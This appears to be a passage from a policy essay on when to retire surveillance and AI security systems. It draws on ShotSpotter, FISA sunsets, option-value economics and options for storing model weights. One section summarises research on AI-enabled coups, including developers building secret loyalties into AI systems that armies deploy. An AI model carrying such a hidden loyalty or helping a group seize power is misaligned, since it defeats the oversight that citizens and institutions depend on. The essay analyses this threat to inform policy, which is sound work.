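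A less visible problem was the demand on officers' time. Chicago was sending officers to about 70 alerts a day, which took up some 75 hours. *The Effect of ShotSpotter Technology on Police Response Times* (Topper and Ferrazares, 2023) used the different dates on which districts received the system to separate its effect from citywide trends. After the system arrived in a district, police took nearly two minutes (13%) longer to reach the most urgent 911 calls and were about 8% less likely to make an arrest. The delays were worst when few officers were on duty, as one would expect if alerts were taking officers away from calls. Arrival times were missing for about 45% of calls, but the time taken to find a free officer, which was always recorded, also rose by a minute.

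Research summarised by the Crime and Justice Research Alliance found that police in Chicago and Kansas City recovered more guns in the areas the system covered, but that it had no effect on the number of shootings in either city or on the share of gun crimes that police solved. *The relative and joint effects of gunshot detection technology* (Piza, 2025) also found no effect on solving shootings in Chicago.

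The UChicago Justice Project's *Chicago After Shotspotter* looked at what happened after the switch-off. Between the first nine months of 2024 and the same months of 2025, police response times to urgent calls improved by 2.36 minutes in the areas that had lost their sensors and by 1.10 minutes elsewhere, a difference of 1.26 minutes. Over the same period, homicides in the areas that had lost their sensors fell by 32.1% and violent crime by 11.3%. A larger figure for the improvement in response times in those areas, 4.2 minutes, compares a spring and summer with an autumn and winter, when there are fewer calls.

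City Journal's *A Weak Justification for Dropping ShotSpotter* (2026) points out that murders were falling steeply across the country. It also doubts that alerts could have slowed the police much, because only 2,000 to 3,000 a month had no matching 911 call, compared with 30,000 to 50,000 urgent calls. That objection has some weight, but a small extra load can cause long waits when every officer is already busy. Robert Vargas, who led the Chicago analysis, told a council committee that it was not meant to "establish definitive causation", according to Axios' *Chicago pols clash over shot detection report* (2026).

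The estimates from the installation and the removal suggest that police took nearly two minutes longer to respond to other emergencies once the sensors were in place, and a little over one minute less once they were gone. It is therefore fairly likely that the system slowed those responses. Neither estimate covers the response to gunfire, which was the system's purpose. Vargas left gunshot calls out because police records did not always distinguish them from alerts.

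Some shooting victims may have died because Chicago switched off its gunshot-detection system. Hecke (2026), in *Chicago voters to weigh in on restoring gunshot-detection technology*, counts 98 cases since the switch-off in which shooting victims seemed to wait a long time for help in areas the system used to cover. Of these victims, 61% died, compared with 21% of everyone shot in the city this year. Hecke's site opposed the removal, and it has no comparable count from the years when the system was running, when it also missed some shootings. A slow response is also more likely to attract attention if the victim dies. Still, 98 cases in 25 months is about four a month, and a few avoidable deaths among them would be too few to notice in the city's crime figures.

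Chicago's experience rules out the catastrophe that some opponents had predicted, but not a smaller loss. The city turned off every sensor at once. It could have learned more by switching them off a few districts at a time, in random order. Topper and Ferrazares got their best evidence from the gradual installation, and a gradual removal would have given the city a chance to measure the effects equally well.

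### Surveillance at home and the seizure of power

A tool bought to catch criminals can also be used to watch everyone else. Licence-plate cameras record every passing car, though American towns bought them mainly to find stolen vehicles and suspects. Flock Safety, a leading supplier, lets police forces search one another's records. In 2025 journalists found that officers had used the network for immigration enforcement and, in one Texas case, to look for a woman who had had an abortion. Austin, Texas, let its contract lapse that June. Evanston, Illinois, cancelled its contract in August, and Santa Cruz, California, did so in January 2026. Evanston had to send Flock a cease-and-desist letter after the company reinstalled cameras it had removed.

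These cities show that a council can leave such a network within months if it rents the equipment and its police still know how to work without it. They provide little evidence of how leaving affects crime, which was falling nationally anyway. They also show that one city can achieve little on its own, because cameras in the next town keep recording the same drivers.

AI could help people in a government or a company stage a coup, which would be much worse than misusing a database. Rulers have always needed other people's cooperation, and a coup can fail if enough soldiers and civil servants refuse to take part. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this check. Their argument is about systems that surpass the best human experts at skills such as designing weapons, planning strategy and breaking into computers. They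 think the most likely plotters would be heads of state, military officials and the leaders of the most advanced AI projects, and that even established democracies would be at risk. Davidson discusses the argument at length in an AXRP interview, *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025).

AI could do the work of people whose consent the plotters would otherwise need, and it could be loyal to the plotters personally. A developer could build a secret loyalty into systems that an army then deployed without knowing about it. A small group might also keep the most capable models for itself. The plotters would also be taking a risk, because they would have to trust the AI with great power and would have few people to check it.

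Military planning shows the mechanism on a small scale. By the Palantir executive's figures, one person with AI can now plan strikes that once took a team of 50. At least one of 50 planners would probably refuse an unlawful order or tell a journalist about it, but a single planner is much less likely to do so. Planning is only a small part of a coup, though, and somebody still has to carry out the plan. The argument is mostly about systems more capable and independent than those armies have given power to so far. It matters for retirement decisions now because a government that waits for proof may by then have dismissed the people who could have refused an unlawful order.

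Giving up a defence can also help a would-be usurper. If a legislature scraps the AI that protects its election computers, a plotter with a powerful model meets less resistance. Retirement could even be part of the plot, since a president might close the tools that auditors and courts use and keep those of the security services. The effect depends on who controls the capability and who would still have one after it was retired. Retiring a system that answers to a single office and needs few people to run it makes a seizure of power harder, but retiring one that lets courts, inspectors or legislators watch that office makes it easier. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend sharing access to powerful AI among several institutions and do not propose doing without it.

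### How a defence looks to a rival

In international relations, a "security dilemma" arises when one state's efforts to protect itself make another feel less safe. The other state arms in response, and both may end up worse off. Robert Jervis argued in a 1978 article that the dilemma is most severe when attacking is easier than defending and when nobody can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones.

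Missile defence is the usual example. It harms nobody by itself, but a state that had it could strike first and hope to stop the retaliation. The United States and the Soviet Union therefore limited their missile defences by treaty in 1972. The United States withdrew in 2002, and in 2018 President Putin presented a set of new nuclear weapons as Russia's response. American missile defence probably explains only part of what Russia built, because Russia had other reasons to modernise its arsenal.

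AI for network security closely fits both of Jervis's conditions. A program that finds flaws in a country's own software will find the same flaws in a rival's copy, and the rival can't tell which use the owner intends. British cyber officials expect AI to favour attackers in the short term. This argument rests on how the tools work. Direct evidence is harder to get because governments rarely reveal which foreign system led them to buy one of their own.

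Retiring a system calms a rival only if the rival can tell that it is gone, which is difficult with software. Retirement may also achieve nothing against a state that was planning to attack anyway. The case for retirement is strongest for tools that speed up attacks, such as those that select targets, and weakest for tools that no rival has reason to fear, such as email filters.

### How lock-in develops

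An organisation is locked in when it can no longer give up a system without unacceptable expense or disruption, whether or not the system is still useful. Lock-in usually develops through decisions that are each sensible. Suppose a headquarters buys an AI tool to help its analysts sort reports. In the first year the money comes from an experimental fund, and the analysts could return to their old method the next morning. The tool does well and gets a permanent budget line, so ending it would take money away from somebody who was counting on it. The headquarters hires engineers and trainers whose careers depend on the tool. It signs a five-year contract with a penalty for leaving early, and other offices connect their own software to it.

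When analysts retire, nobody replaces them, and those who stay lose practice at working unaided. The commander has started to plan on getting an answer within the hour, so the old method would look like a failure even if it worked as well as it did on the day the tool arrived. By this stage nobody is likely to commission a serious evaluation, because there seems little point in paying for a study that could not change anything.

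Difficulty giving up a tool does not prove lock-in, since people also struggle to give up things that work. A rough test is whether the headquarters would buy the tool at today's price if it had never owned one. If it would not, but still can't give the tool up, it is locked in.

Research on large technical systems describes the same resistance on a bigger scale. In the studies Ritchie reviews, the costs and benefits of closing something fall on different people, and the losers organise. Workers at a closing plant know they will lose out, while the taxpayers who save a few pounds each hardly notice. The coalition that wanted the closure may also break up before the work is finished, or a crisis may make closing more expensive. One historian of technology concludes that only extreme outside pressure, such as a war, an oil crisis or government interference, is likely to change the course of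 a mature system.

William Walker, a scholar of nuclear policy, identified six ways in which nuclear weapons become embedded in a state. The left column below lists them as Ritchie describes them, and the right column gives a possible counterpart for each in military AI.

| How nuclear weapons become embedded | Possible counterpart in military AI |
|---|---|
| The state builds an "estate" of laboratories, weapons and command networks | Secure data centres, data feeds and shared platforms |
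| Military doctrine and practice incorporate the weapons | War plans that assume targeting at the speed of AI |
| Officials describe threats in ways that make an arsenal seem necessary | Officials cite a rival's AI as a reason to keep every system |
| People come to see the weapons as part of national identity | Pride in being a leading AI power |
| Belief in deterrence hardens into dogma | A fixed belief that the faster side wins |
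| Other states accept the programme and attach prestige to it | Status from a high place in AI rankings |

Maven already shows the first two counterparts, with a place in the budget and over 100,000 users. Identity and prestige probably matter less, because few citizens have heard of any particular military AI system or would miss it. Even so, a government could retire dozens of individual models and remain just as committed to the platform they run on.

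Lock-in is not permanent, however. A nuclear weapons complex survives only as long as people keep funding it, recruiting for it and persuading politicians to support it, as the decline of the American complex in the 1990s showed. Ritchie also draws on research showing that deliberately ending a system requires dedicated institutions. The effort to end nuclear testing, for instance, produced a global monitoring network and a treaty organisation. An operator who wants to shut down an AI system could start by putting one official in charge of the closure, with a budget for retraining the staff.

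Pressure to restore a system can last long after it is switched off, as it did in Chicago. ShotSpotter's maker, SoundThinking, published a rebuttal of the Vargas analysis in *Evaluating Gunshot Detection Technology Impact Requires the Right Measures*. It had also paid for a poll of 616 likely voters, which it presents in *What Chicago Voters Think About Gunshot Detection, and Why We Asked*. The city budgeted $9 million for a replacement in 2025 and asked for a citywide system that would report gunfire within 60 seconds with 95% accuracy. WTTW News found it unclear whether any such product exists.

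In November 2026, Chicago voters overwhelmingly supported bringing gunshot detection back in a non-binding ballot, according to CBS News' *Chicago voters back return of gunshot detection technology*. The city had already announced a trial in six police districts. Two weeks after the vote, the council gave the chief procurement officer 30 days to award a contract or explain the delay (Lum, 2026, *Chicago City Council sets 30-day deadline for ShotSpotter replacement*).

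Some of this is lock-in, since a supplier wants its customer back and residents had come to expect the service. But Peter Chico, an alderman and former police officer, reasonably asks, "What about when there are no calls?" People who live near frequent shootings may value even a small chance that somebody will come, and no study has shown that they are wrong to.

### When a sunset clause works

ShotSpotter was easier to end because its contract had an expiry date, and the mayor could decline to renew it. A sunset clause similarly makes a law or programme lapse on a set date unless somebody acts to continue it. This moves the burden of winning a vote from the system's opponents to its supporters. Britain's rolling Ten Year Rule, by contrast, continued unless somebody acted to end it.

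Congress has tested expiry dates on surveillance powers since 2001. The Patriot Act, passed six weeks after the attacks of 11 September, set 16 surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005. In March 2006 Congress made 14 of them permanent. It kept expiry dates on the other two and on a related power from 2004, then extended all three several times, including for four years in 2011. Most of the public did not know that the National Security Agency was using one of the three to collect the phone records of millions of Americans in bulk.

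Edward Snowden, a contractor, revealed the programme in 2013. A federal oversight board reported the following January that it had not found one case in which the programme made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. When the powers came up for renewal in 2015, Congress let them lapse for a day and then passed a law ending bulk collection. The three powers expired in March 2020. Congress had renewed them routinely at the 2011 deadline, and the main difference in 2015 was that legislators and the public knew about the programme. An appeals court had also just ruled against it, so the deadline was not the only cause of the reform.

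Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, added in 2008, is a harder case because the intelligence agencies rely on it heavily. It lets them collect the messages of foreigners abroad without a court order for each target. Some of these messages are to or from Americans, and officials can search the collection for a particular American. Brookings notes that in December 2024 a federal judge in New York supported the argument for requiring a warrant, while the special court that supervises the programme has rejected it. Congress made 56 changes to the law in 2024, but according to CyberScoop's *The surveillance law Congress can't quit*, supporters and critics could not agree on what the resulting numbers showed.

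Section 702 was due to expire again in April 2026. Congress extended it by ten days and then by about six weeks, with the House passing the second extension by 261 votes to 111 (The Washington Times, 2026). A further extension failed in June, and the law was repealed automatically on 12 June. EPIC (2026), a privacy group, blamed Republican leaders for refusing to allow votes on reforms. It called this the law's first lapse, but The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) counts a brief one in 2024, when the Senate narrowly missed a midnight deadline.

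The surveillance continued after the law lapsed because existing orders stay in force until they expire, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* explains. According to the Brennan Center, the supervising court had approved the latest set on 17 March, which carried the programme into March 2027. When Yahoo tried to refuse an order during a similar gap in 2008, the court made it comply. The lapse therefore shows that Congress can let a major security law expire, but it gives no evidence of what would happen if the collection stopped.

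Glenn Gerstell, a former general counsel of the National Security Agency, told Michigan Public (2026) that the lapse was clearly not "a horrific risk", but he thought it irresponsible to accept any risk that Congress could reduce to zero. This reasoning would justify renewing almost any security system indefinitely, because switching one off always carries some risk. It also leaves out the risks of keeping the system, which Congress can't reduce to zero by voting to renew it.

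According to *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (McDaniel, 2026), officials credit Section 702 with contributing to over 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing. Even if an agency that wants renewal has chosen a flattering measure, few legislators would want to be responsible for losing that much. A sunset clause therefore works best if its date comes early, before an organisation has built its work around the system. After that, the vote tends to become a formality, and legislators pass a short extension whenever the two sides fail to agree.

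An AI capability's expiry date should apply to the permission to run the system as well as to the law or contract behind it. Before that date, the operator could switch the system off as a trial and give the results to someone who does not depend on the system's budget. Whoever decides on renewal also needs the option to renew only part of the system, because an all-or-nothing choice favours full renewal.

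A fixed end date creates its own risk if the system defends against an active enemy, who may wait for it. An operator can reduce this risk by keeping the date secret, but secrecy also kept the public from judging the bulk phone programme in 2011. It may be safer to set a firm date for reviewing such a system and keep it running until the reviewers decide, provided they can't postpone the decision.

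## Deciding under uncertainty whether to keep, pause or scrap

A review date is worth setting only if the reviewers might learn something by then that would change their decision. Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open while waiting for such information "option value". They developed the idea for forests, mines and ships, and an operator can use it to decide how much to spend on keeping a system that nobody currently needs.

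In an invented example, an agency has an AI tool that defends its networks against a type of attack that seems to have died out. The agency can keep the tool on standby, maintained but not in use, for $20 million a year. Restarting it would cost $30 million and take less than six months. Scrapping the tool would save the $20 million a year, but rebuilding it would cost $150 million and take 18 months. The agency expects six months' warning if the attacks return, so it would be unprotected for 12 months while it rebuilt the tool, and would suffer $40 million in damage each month. These costs are undiscounted, so a dollar spent in ten years counts as much as a dollar spent today.

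If the agency scraps the tool and the threat then returns, the bill in millions of dollars is

150 + (12 × 40) = 630

With the tool on standby, the bill is only the $30 million restart. Standby therefore saves $600 million if the threat returns, in exchange for $20 million a year. It pays when

yearly chance of return > 20 ÷ 600 = 3.3%

The table gives the expected cost of each choice over one year, which is the sum of each outcome's cost multiplied by its probability.

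| Yearly chance that the threat returns | Scrap, $ million | Standby, $ million |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6.3 | 20.3 |
| 3.3% | 21 | 21 |
| 10% | 63 | 23 |
| 20% | 126 | 26 |

The break-even chance depends much more on how long rebuilding takes than on how much it costs. If the agency could rebuild in nine months, it would be unprotected for three months instead of 12. The bill after scrapping would fall to $270 million, standby would save $240 million, and the break-even chance would rise to 20 ÷ 240, or 8.3%. If rebuilding were free but still took 18 months, the break-even chance would be only 4.4%. Falling AI prices are therefore a weak reason to scrap this tool unless rebuilding also gets faster.

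A rebuild within six months would pass the warning-time test, because the agency would never be unprotected. Standby could still save money, but only if the yearly chance of needing the tool exceeded 20 ÷ 120, or 16.7%. The agency should also count the expected harm from accidents and misuse while it keeps the tool. If it estimates that harm at $10 million a year, the yearly cost of standby rises to $30 million and the original break-even chance rises from 3.3% to 5%.

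### What a review is worth

So far the agency has made one choice without expecting to learn anything afterwards. Two papers examined how expecting to learn more later changes a decision. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that uncertainty about environmental costs can lower the net benefit of a development and so justify restricting it. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. He proved that planners who replace uncertain values with their averages will make irreversible choices too often, even if they don't mind taking risks.

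OECD's *Quasi-option value* explains the reasoning with the example of a forest that a government could turn into farmland. If the government fells the trees now, it may discover too late that the forest held something valuable. If it waits and discovers nothing, it can still fell them. Waiting lets it use what it learns to decide, an advantage that a comparison of averages leaves out. According to *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, the effect holds more widely than economists had recognised, but it can fail for people who strongly prefer steady consumption to shifting it between years.

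Suppose the agency can hold a review after one year that will settle whether the threat is returning, and that the chance of this is 10%. If the answer is no, the threat has gone for good. The expected costs, in millions of dollars, are:

- scrap now: 10% × 630 = 63
- keep for a year, then restart or scrap: 20 + (10% × 30) = 23
- commit to ten years of standby: (10 × 20) + (10% × 30) = 203

Keeping the tool on standby for one year and then deciding costs $40 million less than scrapping it now. The agency pays for the year of standby but avoids a 10% chance of the $630 million bill. A planner who compares scrapping only with ten years of standby will miss this option and scrap the tool, because scrapping is $140 million cheaper than ten years of standby.

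Economists measure the benefit of waiting in two ways, and a planner can easily quote the wrong one. *What's the Option?* (Traeger, 2013) explains the difference. The measure that grew out of the 1974 papers is the value of learning to someone who has already decided to wait. If the agency kept its tool for a year and learned nothing, its best choice would then be to scrap it, at an expected total cost of 20 + 63 = $83 million. With the review, the expected cost is $23 million, so the information is worth $60 million.

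The other measure comes from *Investment under Uncertainty* (Dixit and Pindyck, 1994), which treats investment projects like financial options. It is how much more waiting is worth than the best choice available to someone who has to commit today. For the agency, that is 63 − 23 = $40 million. This is $20 million less than the first figure because it includes the cost of the extra year, which a manager who quotes $60 million as the gain from waiting has left out.

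Waiting can cost more than it saves. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, describes a factory that costs $800 to build and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 today, and next year the price will move permanently to $150 or $50 with equal probability. At 10% interest, a firm that builds now expects a profit of $300. If it waits a year and builds only if the price has risen, it expects $386, so the option to wait is worth $86. But if the factory costs less than $642, the firm should build now, because it would lose more income by waiting than it would save by not building when the price falls. Similarly, the agency should scrap the tool without waiting for the review if keeping it on standby would cost more than $60 million a year.

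### Why there is a range in which neither closing nor restarting pays

An operator also needs to know when to pause a running system and when to restart a paused one. These decisions need separate thresholds whenever restarting costs money. Jan Mossin, a Norwegian economist, worked out why for ships in 1968, and Paxson (2016) reconstructs his model in *Nordic Nugget*. In the model, running a ship costs 25 per period and keeping it laid up costs 5. Revenue rises or falls by one unit each period, with equal probability, between a floor of 10 and a ceiling of 50.

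If laying up and restarting were free, the owner would switch whenever revenue crossed 20, because at that level a running ship and an idle one both lose 5. But suppose a restart costs 288. At a revenue of 18, laying up a running ship would cut the loss from 7 to 5 per period. The owner would need 144 periods of that saving to pay for the restart, and revenue may well recover before then, so it is better to keep the ship running. At a revenue of 22, restarting an idle ship would also gain 2 per period and take 144 periods to recover the cost, so it is better to leave it idle.

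Mossin's formula for the two thresholds is

(running cost − lay-up cost) ± ∛(¾ × cost of laying up and restarting)

which here gives (25 − 5) ± ∛216, or 20 ± 6. The owner should lay up a running ship when revenue falls to 14 and restart an idle one when it rises to 26. Because of the cube root, even a cheap restart leaves a wide range. If it cost 48, a sixth as much, the thresholds would still be about 16.7 and 23.3. The range also widens when revenue is more volatile. With twice the variance and the original restart cost, the thresholds move to about 10.5 and 29.5.

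Drillship owners faced this kind of decision after the oil price crashed in 2014. The rent for a large drillship fell from about $620,000 a day at the end of 2012 to $200,000 by the end of 2016. Martin and Brandão estimate in *Oversupply of Offshore Drilling Rigs and Optimal Strategy* that a working drillship then brought in $41.5 million a year and cost $45.6 million to run, a loss of $4.1 million. An idle one cost about $5.5 million a year to maintain, so the owner of a working ship did better to keep it working. Restarting an idle ship would have saved its owner only $1.4 million a year and cost $60 million, so in the same market that owner was right to leave it idle.

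Scrapping was unattractive too, because an owner could get about $30 million for the steel, whereas a new drillship cost $346.5 million. Martin and Brandão conclude that owners should keep their idle ships, though their cost figures are approximations taken from industry websites. At the end of 2018, the industry had 52 of its 109 drillships laid up.

Avinash Dixit extended this reasoning in 1989 to firms that enter and leave a market, and his later book with Pindyck combined investing, mothballing, restarting and scrapping in one model. *Investment and Hysteresis* (Dixit, 1992) uses the approach to explain why firms put up with operating losses for long periods, and why they don't invest as soon as the price rises above their costs. "Hysteresis" means an effect outlasts its cause, as when a plant closed because of low prices stays closed after prices recover.

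For the agency's tool, the level of threat takes the place of the price. If the tool costs $50 million a year to run, standby saves $30 million a year. A restart costs $30 million, so the agency gains from a pause only if it lasts more than a year, and one quiet month is not enough reason to begin one. Another agency facing the same threat, with the same tool already on standby, could be right not to restart it. It can also make sense to keep a tool one would not buy today, so a system still running in a quiet period is not necessarily locked in.

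The best policy is less obvious when scrapping is also an option. In *An Investment Model with Switching Costs and the Option to Abandon*, Zervos, Oliveira and Duckworth (2016) solved a model in which an owner can run a project, pause it or abandon it for good. The best policy takes eight forms, depending on the costs. In some of these, the owner of a struggling project should keep running it until the outlook becomes clearer. If the outlook improves a little, the owner should pause the project, because a restart is now likely enough to justify the expense of pausing. If the outlook worsens, the owner should abandon the project without pausing it first. An agency that can't decide what to do with a struggling tool may therefore do better to keep running it for a few more months than to put it on standby as a compromise.

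The best evidence that owners behave this way comes from gold mines. *When are real options exercised?* (Moel and Tufano, 1999) tracked 285 North American mines from 1988 to 1997. As the gold price fell from about $470 to $330 an ounce between 1988 and 1993, the share of working mines that had closed for economic reasons rose from 4% to 16%. The price recovered through late 1995, but few of the closed mines reopened. With other factors at their average, a mine that was open one year had a 91.5% chance of being open the next, compared with 16% for a closed one. Owners were also less likely to close an open mine when the gold price was more volatile, as the theory predicts.

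Moel and Tufano's study of gold mines suggests that a closure described as temporary may become permanent. They counted 86 closures for economic reasons and only 10 reopenings. This partly reflects the gold price, which fell again in 1996 and 1997, and some owners may have privately given up on mines they listed as temporarily closed. But the results hardly changed when the researchers left out 46 mines that had produced nothing for at least two years. They also found that the decision to close a mine depended on how profitable the company's other mines and businesses were, which the theory doesn't account for. A security agency may likewise pause a tool because another project has overspent, and such a pause will probably end when money is available, regardless of how the threat has changed.

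For experimental systems, the advice to hold on may be wrong. *Reverse Hysteresis* (Weeds, 1999) models a firm whose research may fail. It finds that the firm should often drop the project quickly as its prospects decline, sometimes while it still expects a profit. An AI tool that has never worked reliably is more like such a project than like a drillship.

### A review that fails to end the system

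The agency's $40 million advantage from waiting depends on its scrapping the tool if the review finds no threat. By then, for the reasons that produce lock-in, it may be unable or unwilling to do so. Suppose an unneeded tool survives the review and stays on standby for the other nine years, at a further 9 × 20 = $180 million. The expected cost of waiting becomes

23 + (chance of this × 180)

and waiting is no longer cheaper than scrapping now once that chance exceeds 40 ÷ 180, or 22%. This is the chance that the threat has gone and the tool survives anyway. Since the threat has a 90% chance of being gone, the agency can tolerate a failure rate of about 25% in reviews that find no threat. Congress renewed its expiring surveillance powers far more often than that, although agencies relied on those powers every day and nobody would be using a tool on standby.

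A short overrun is much less serious. If the agency keeps the tool for only two more years, the extra cost is $40 million, so waiting would be no worse than scrapping it now even if an overrun were certain. The first review therefore doesn't have to work, provided another follows soon and somebody has the power to act on it. An agency that can't arrange this should consider scrapping the tool now, even though waiting appears cheaper.

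### When nothing will be learned

The calculation also assumes that the agency will learn something from the review. According to the OECD, delay gains nothing if further information can't resolve the ignorance. The agency would then pay $20 million and face the same choice a year later. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (Bernanke, 1980) gives the matching rule, which is to stop waiting when the cost of deferring exceeds the expected value of the information. Before paying for standby, the agency should write down what evidence it expects to have in a year and which findings would lead it to scrap the tool. If nobody can name any such findings, it should decide now.

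The evidence doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose the review never raises a false alarm but misses some returning threats, after which the agency scraps the tool and later pays the full $630 million. If the review catches half of them, waiting costs

20 + (5% × 30) + (5% × 630) = 53

which is still less than the $63 million for scrapping now. Waiting remains cheaper as long as the review catches more than a third of returning threats. Even so, a tool on standby detects nothing, so the evidence for the review will have to come from elsewhere.

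### When the probabilities are guesses

Nobody has good statistics on how often a vanished cyber threat returns, and the 10% in the example is made up. The calculation can still help, because the agency only needs to know whether the chance is above or below 3.3%. If credible estimates run from 5% to 20%, standby is cheaper across the whole range, so the experts don't need to agree on a figure.

If the estimates run from 1% to 10%, they fall on both sides of the threshold, and the agency can compare the cost of each mistake. Standby wastes $14 million a year if the true chance is 1%, while scrapping costs an extra $40 million if it is 10%. A cautious agency could assume the least favourable chance in the range and pick the cheaper option at that chance, which at 10% is standby. Under the same rule, an agency with a range of 1% to 3% would scrap the capability, because scrapping costs $18.9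 million and standby $20.9 million. A manager could still manipulate the rule by stretching the range, so here too the estimates need an independent source.

A stricter rule is to ignore probabilities and choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Scrapping could cost $630 million and a year of standby no more than $50 million, so the rule favors standby. It would do so at any standby price up to $600 million a year, however unlikely the threat. An agency that applied this rule to every system would never retire anything, so it makes sense to reserve the rule for losses from which the agency or the country could not recover.

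The other inputs may matter more than the option value. OECD describes a 2002 study of tropical forests in Costa Rica which found that uncertainty justified conserving more forest. But this effect mattered considerably less than ordinary valuation questions, such as how much the forest was worth to the rest of the world. An agency that has guessed that a month without protection would cost $40 million would probably learn more by checking that figure than by refining its model of the option value.

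### When the losses could be catastrophic

Expected costs are a good guide for an organisation that faces many moderate risks, because its good and bad luck tends to even out, but a poor guide to a disaster that can happen only once. Suppose scrapping the tool creates a one-in-10,000 chance each year of an attack causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected loss is $100 million a year, five times the cost of standby. If the chance is instead one in a million, the expected loss is $1 million a year, and standby looks like a waste. The agency has no evidence that could distinguish between these two chances, so the result depends entirely on which one it assumes.

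The worst-case rule is easier to justify here, because the agency can at least say which outcome it is determined to avoid. But the rule gives no answer if keeping the system could also end in disaster, for example because someone might use it to seize power. The OECD notes a similar problem in climate policy, where a government that acts early may waste money it can't recover, and one that waits may allow warming it can't undo. Sunstein (2008) points out in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* that any loss is irreversible in a sense, because time runs in only one direction. Irreversibility alone is therefore not enough to rule out an option. The agency has to compare how each disaster could happen and how soon anyone would notice, and then look for a course that makes both disasters less likely.

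### When the reserve provokes a rival

In all these calculations, the chance that the threat returns doesn't depend on what the agency does. That assumption is reasonable for criminals, who don't care what the agency keeps in storage, but a rival state may arm in response to a stored system.

Suppose the chance of the threat returning is 10% while the tool is on standby but would drop to 3% if the agency scrapped it. Standby still costs 20 + (10% × 30) = $23 million. Scrapping now costs 3% × 630 = $18.9 million, down from the earlier $63 million, so it is the better choice. To be worth doing for this reason, scrapping would have to cut the risk below 3.7% (23 ÷ 630), a reduction of nearly two-thirds. Few defensive tools are likely to alarm a rival so much that scrapping them would reduce the risk by that amount.

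The comparison probably understates the case for scrapping. It assumes that a restarted tool would stop all the damage, but a rival that had been arming against the tool might have found a way around it. But if the agency scraps the tool and the rival suspects it of keeping a copy, the rival will go on arming, and the agency will have given up its protection and got nothing in return.

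## Choosing between standby, storage and deletion, and carrying it out

The agency in that example could only keep its tool on standby or scrap it. A real operator has at least five options, because it can keep some parts of an AI system and give up others. The table lists these options from easiest to hardest to reverse.

| Option | What the operator keeps | Cost | How it decays | Exposure to theft or misuse |
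|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel running | Everything, but nobody acts on the system's answers | Close to normal running cost | Hardly at all, though users lose practice | The same as in normal use |
| Standby | A loaded, approved system and a small team | Mainly salaries and secure computers | Staff leave and the model dates | A working system that few people watch |
| Full archive | The weights and all the software around them | Small | Newer machines can't run old software; approvals lapse | One theft yields a complete system |
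| Data and recipe | Training data, code and settings, but no weights | Small until the new training run | Data dates and suppliers drop old tools | Sensitive data, though a thief must still train the model |
| Deletion | Records of what the system did | None after the wipe | People forget how it worked | Any copy the operator missed |

In parallel running, which engineers call shadow mode, the system still receives live data and produces answers, so the operator can measure how well it works. This costs nearly as much as normal use, so it suits the months around a changeover better than a long period on standby. The answers have to stay hidden from the analysts doing the work. Otherwise, the analysts may still be relying on the system when the operator concludes that they can manage without it.

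While a system is on standby, a small team installs security updates, renews its accreditation and tests it. Standby is the option most open to misuse by insiders, because anyone with authority over the system can have it running again quickly, perhaps for a purpose nobody approved. An operator can require two officials from different organisations to authorise a restart, but this makes the decision to restart slower.

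A full archive is remarkably cheap. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, fills two terabytes. At a typical commercial price of about two cents per gigabyte a month, storing it costs

2,000 gigabytes × $0.02 × 12 months = $480 a year

Storage on a classified network costs more, but very little compared with a team's salaries. The archive's small size also makes it easy to steal. A thief could copy the two terabytes in about four and a half hours over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. If the operator limits traffic out of the store to ten megabits per second, the copy takes more than 18 days, which gives somebody a chance to notice. Keeping the archive off any network is safer still. The operator can also keep the software and the decryption keys in separate places, so that no single theft yields a working system.

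An operator that keeps only the data and the recipe will get a somewhat different model when it retrains. *Nuclear Weapons Reconstitution and its Discontents* (Ford 2010) describes a comparable problem that American nuclear laboratories had with plutonium pits, the cores of warheads. After the Rocky Flats plant closed in 1989, the Los Alamos laboratory had to make pits for the W88 warhead in less space and under stricter safety rules. Los Alamos cast its pits, whereas Rocky Flats had wrought them, and this changed their performance slightly. The laboratory delivered a new pit in 2003, but none passed the official quality review until 2007. A retrained model may match the old one's average score but fail on different cases, so it needs a full set of tests and a new accreditation.

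Anyone who wants the capability gone for good will welcome this difficulty. Foreign Policy In Focus argued in reply to Ford that fading nuclear knowledge gives hope for disarmament.

Deleting a system leaves the least to steal, but it also destroys evidence. NIST, the US standards agency, warns in its guidance on AI risk that "indiscriminate termination or deletion" may increase an organisation's risk, since regulators or investigators may need the system later. Someone wrongly accused by a fraud-detection program, for example, may need the model to find out why it flagged them. If a system was unlawful, the operator could delete its own copies and leave one with a court or an inspector, who may test it but not use it in operation.

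The choice depends partly on how much warning the operator will have. A tool that defends networks against fast-changing attackers probably needs to stay on standby, since an archived copy will be out of date when the attack comes. For a threat that takes years to build, an archive and a few people who keep their skills current may be enough. If the main danger is misuse at home, the operator has to consider the data as well as the model. A surveillance tool's store of private messages may be more dangerous than its weights, in which case keeping the data and the recipe is hardly safer than keeping everything. The weights can also reveal some of the data. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), the White House budget office's rules for civilian agencies, tells those agencies to assess whether their models could reveal sensitive details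 of their training data.

### The American warhead reserve and the race to rearm

The American stock of undeployed nuclear warheads is the longest-running example of a deliberate reserve. In 1994 the Clinton administration named its policy "lead and hedge". The United States would lead in reducing deployed weapons but keep a significant number of the withdrawn warheads in case relations with Russia worsened. It would also keep missiles and bombers with room for those warheads, which would otherwise have been of little use in a crisis.

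Later administrations planned to rely less on stored warheads and more on the ability to make new ones. The Obama administration's 2010 review tied the expected cuts in the reserve to the restoration of the factories. The same approach is attractive for AI, where an agency could keep its people, data and approvals in order and buy a newer model when it needs one. Before deleting its old model, the agency should show that it can get a new one approved and working in time.

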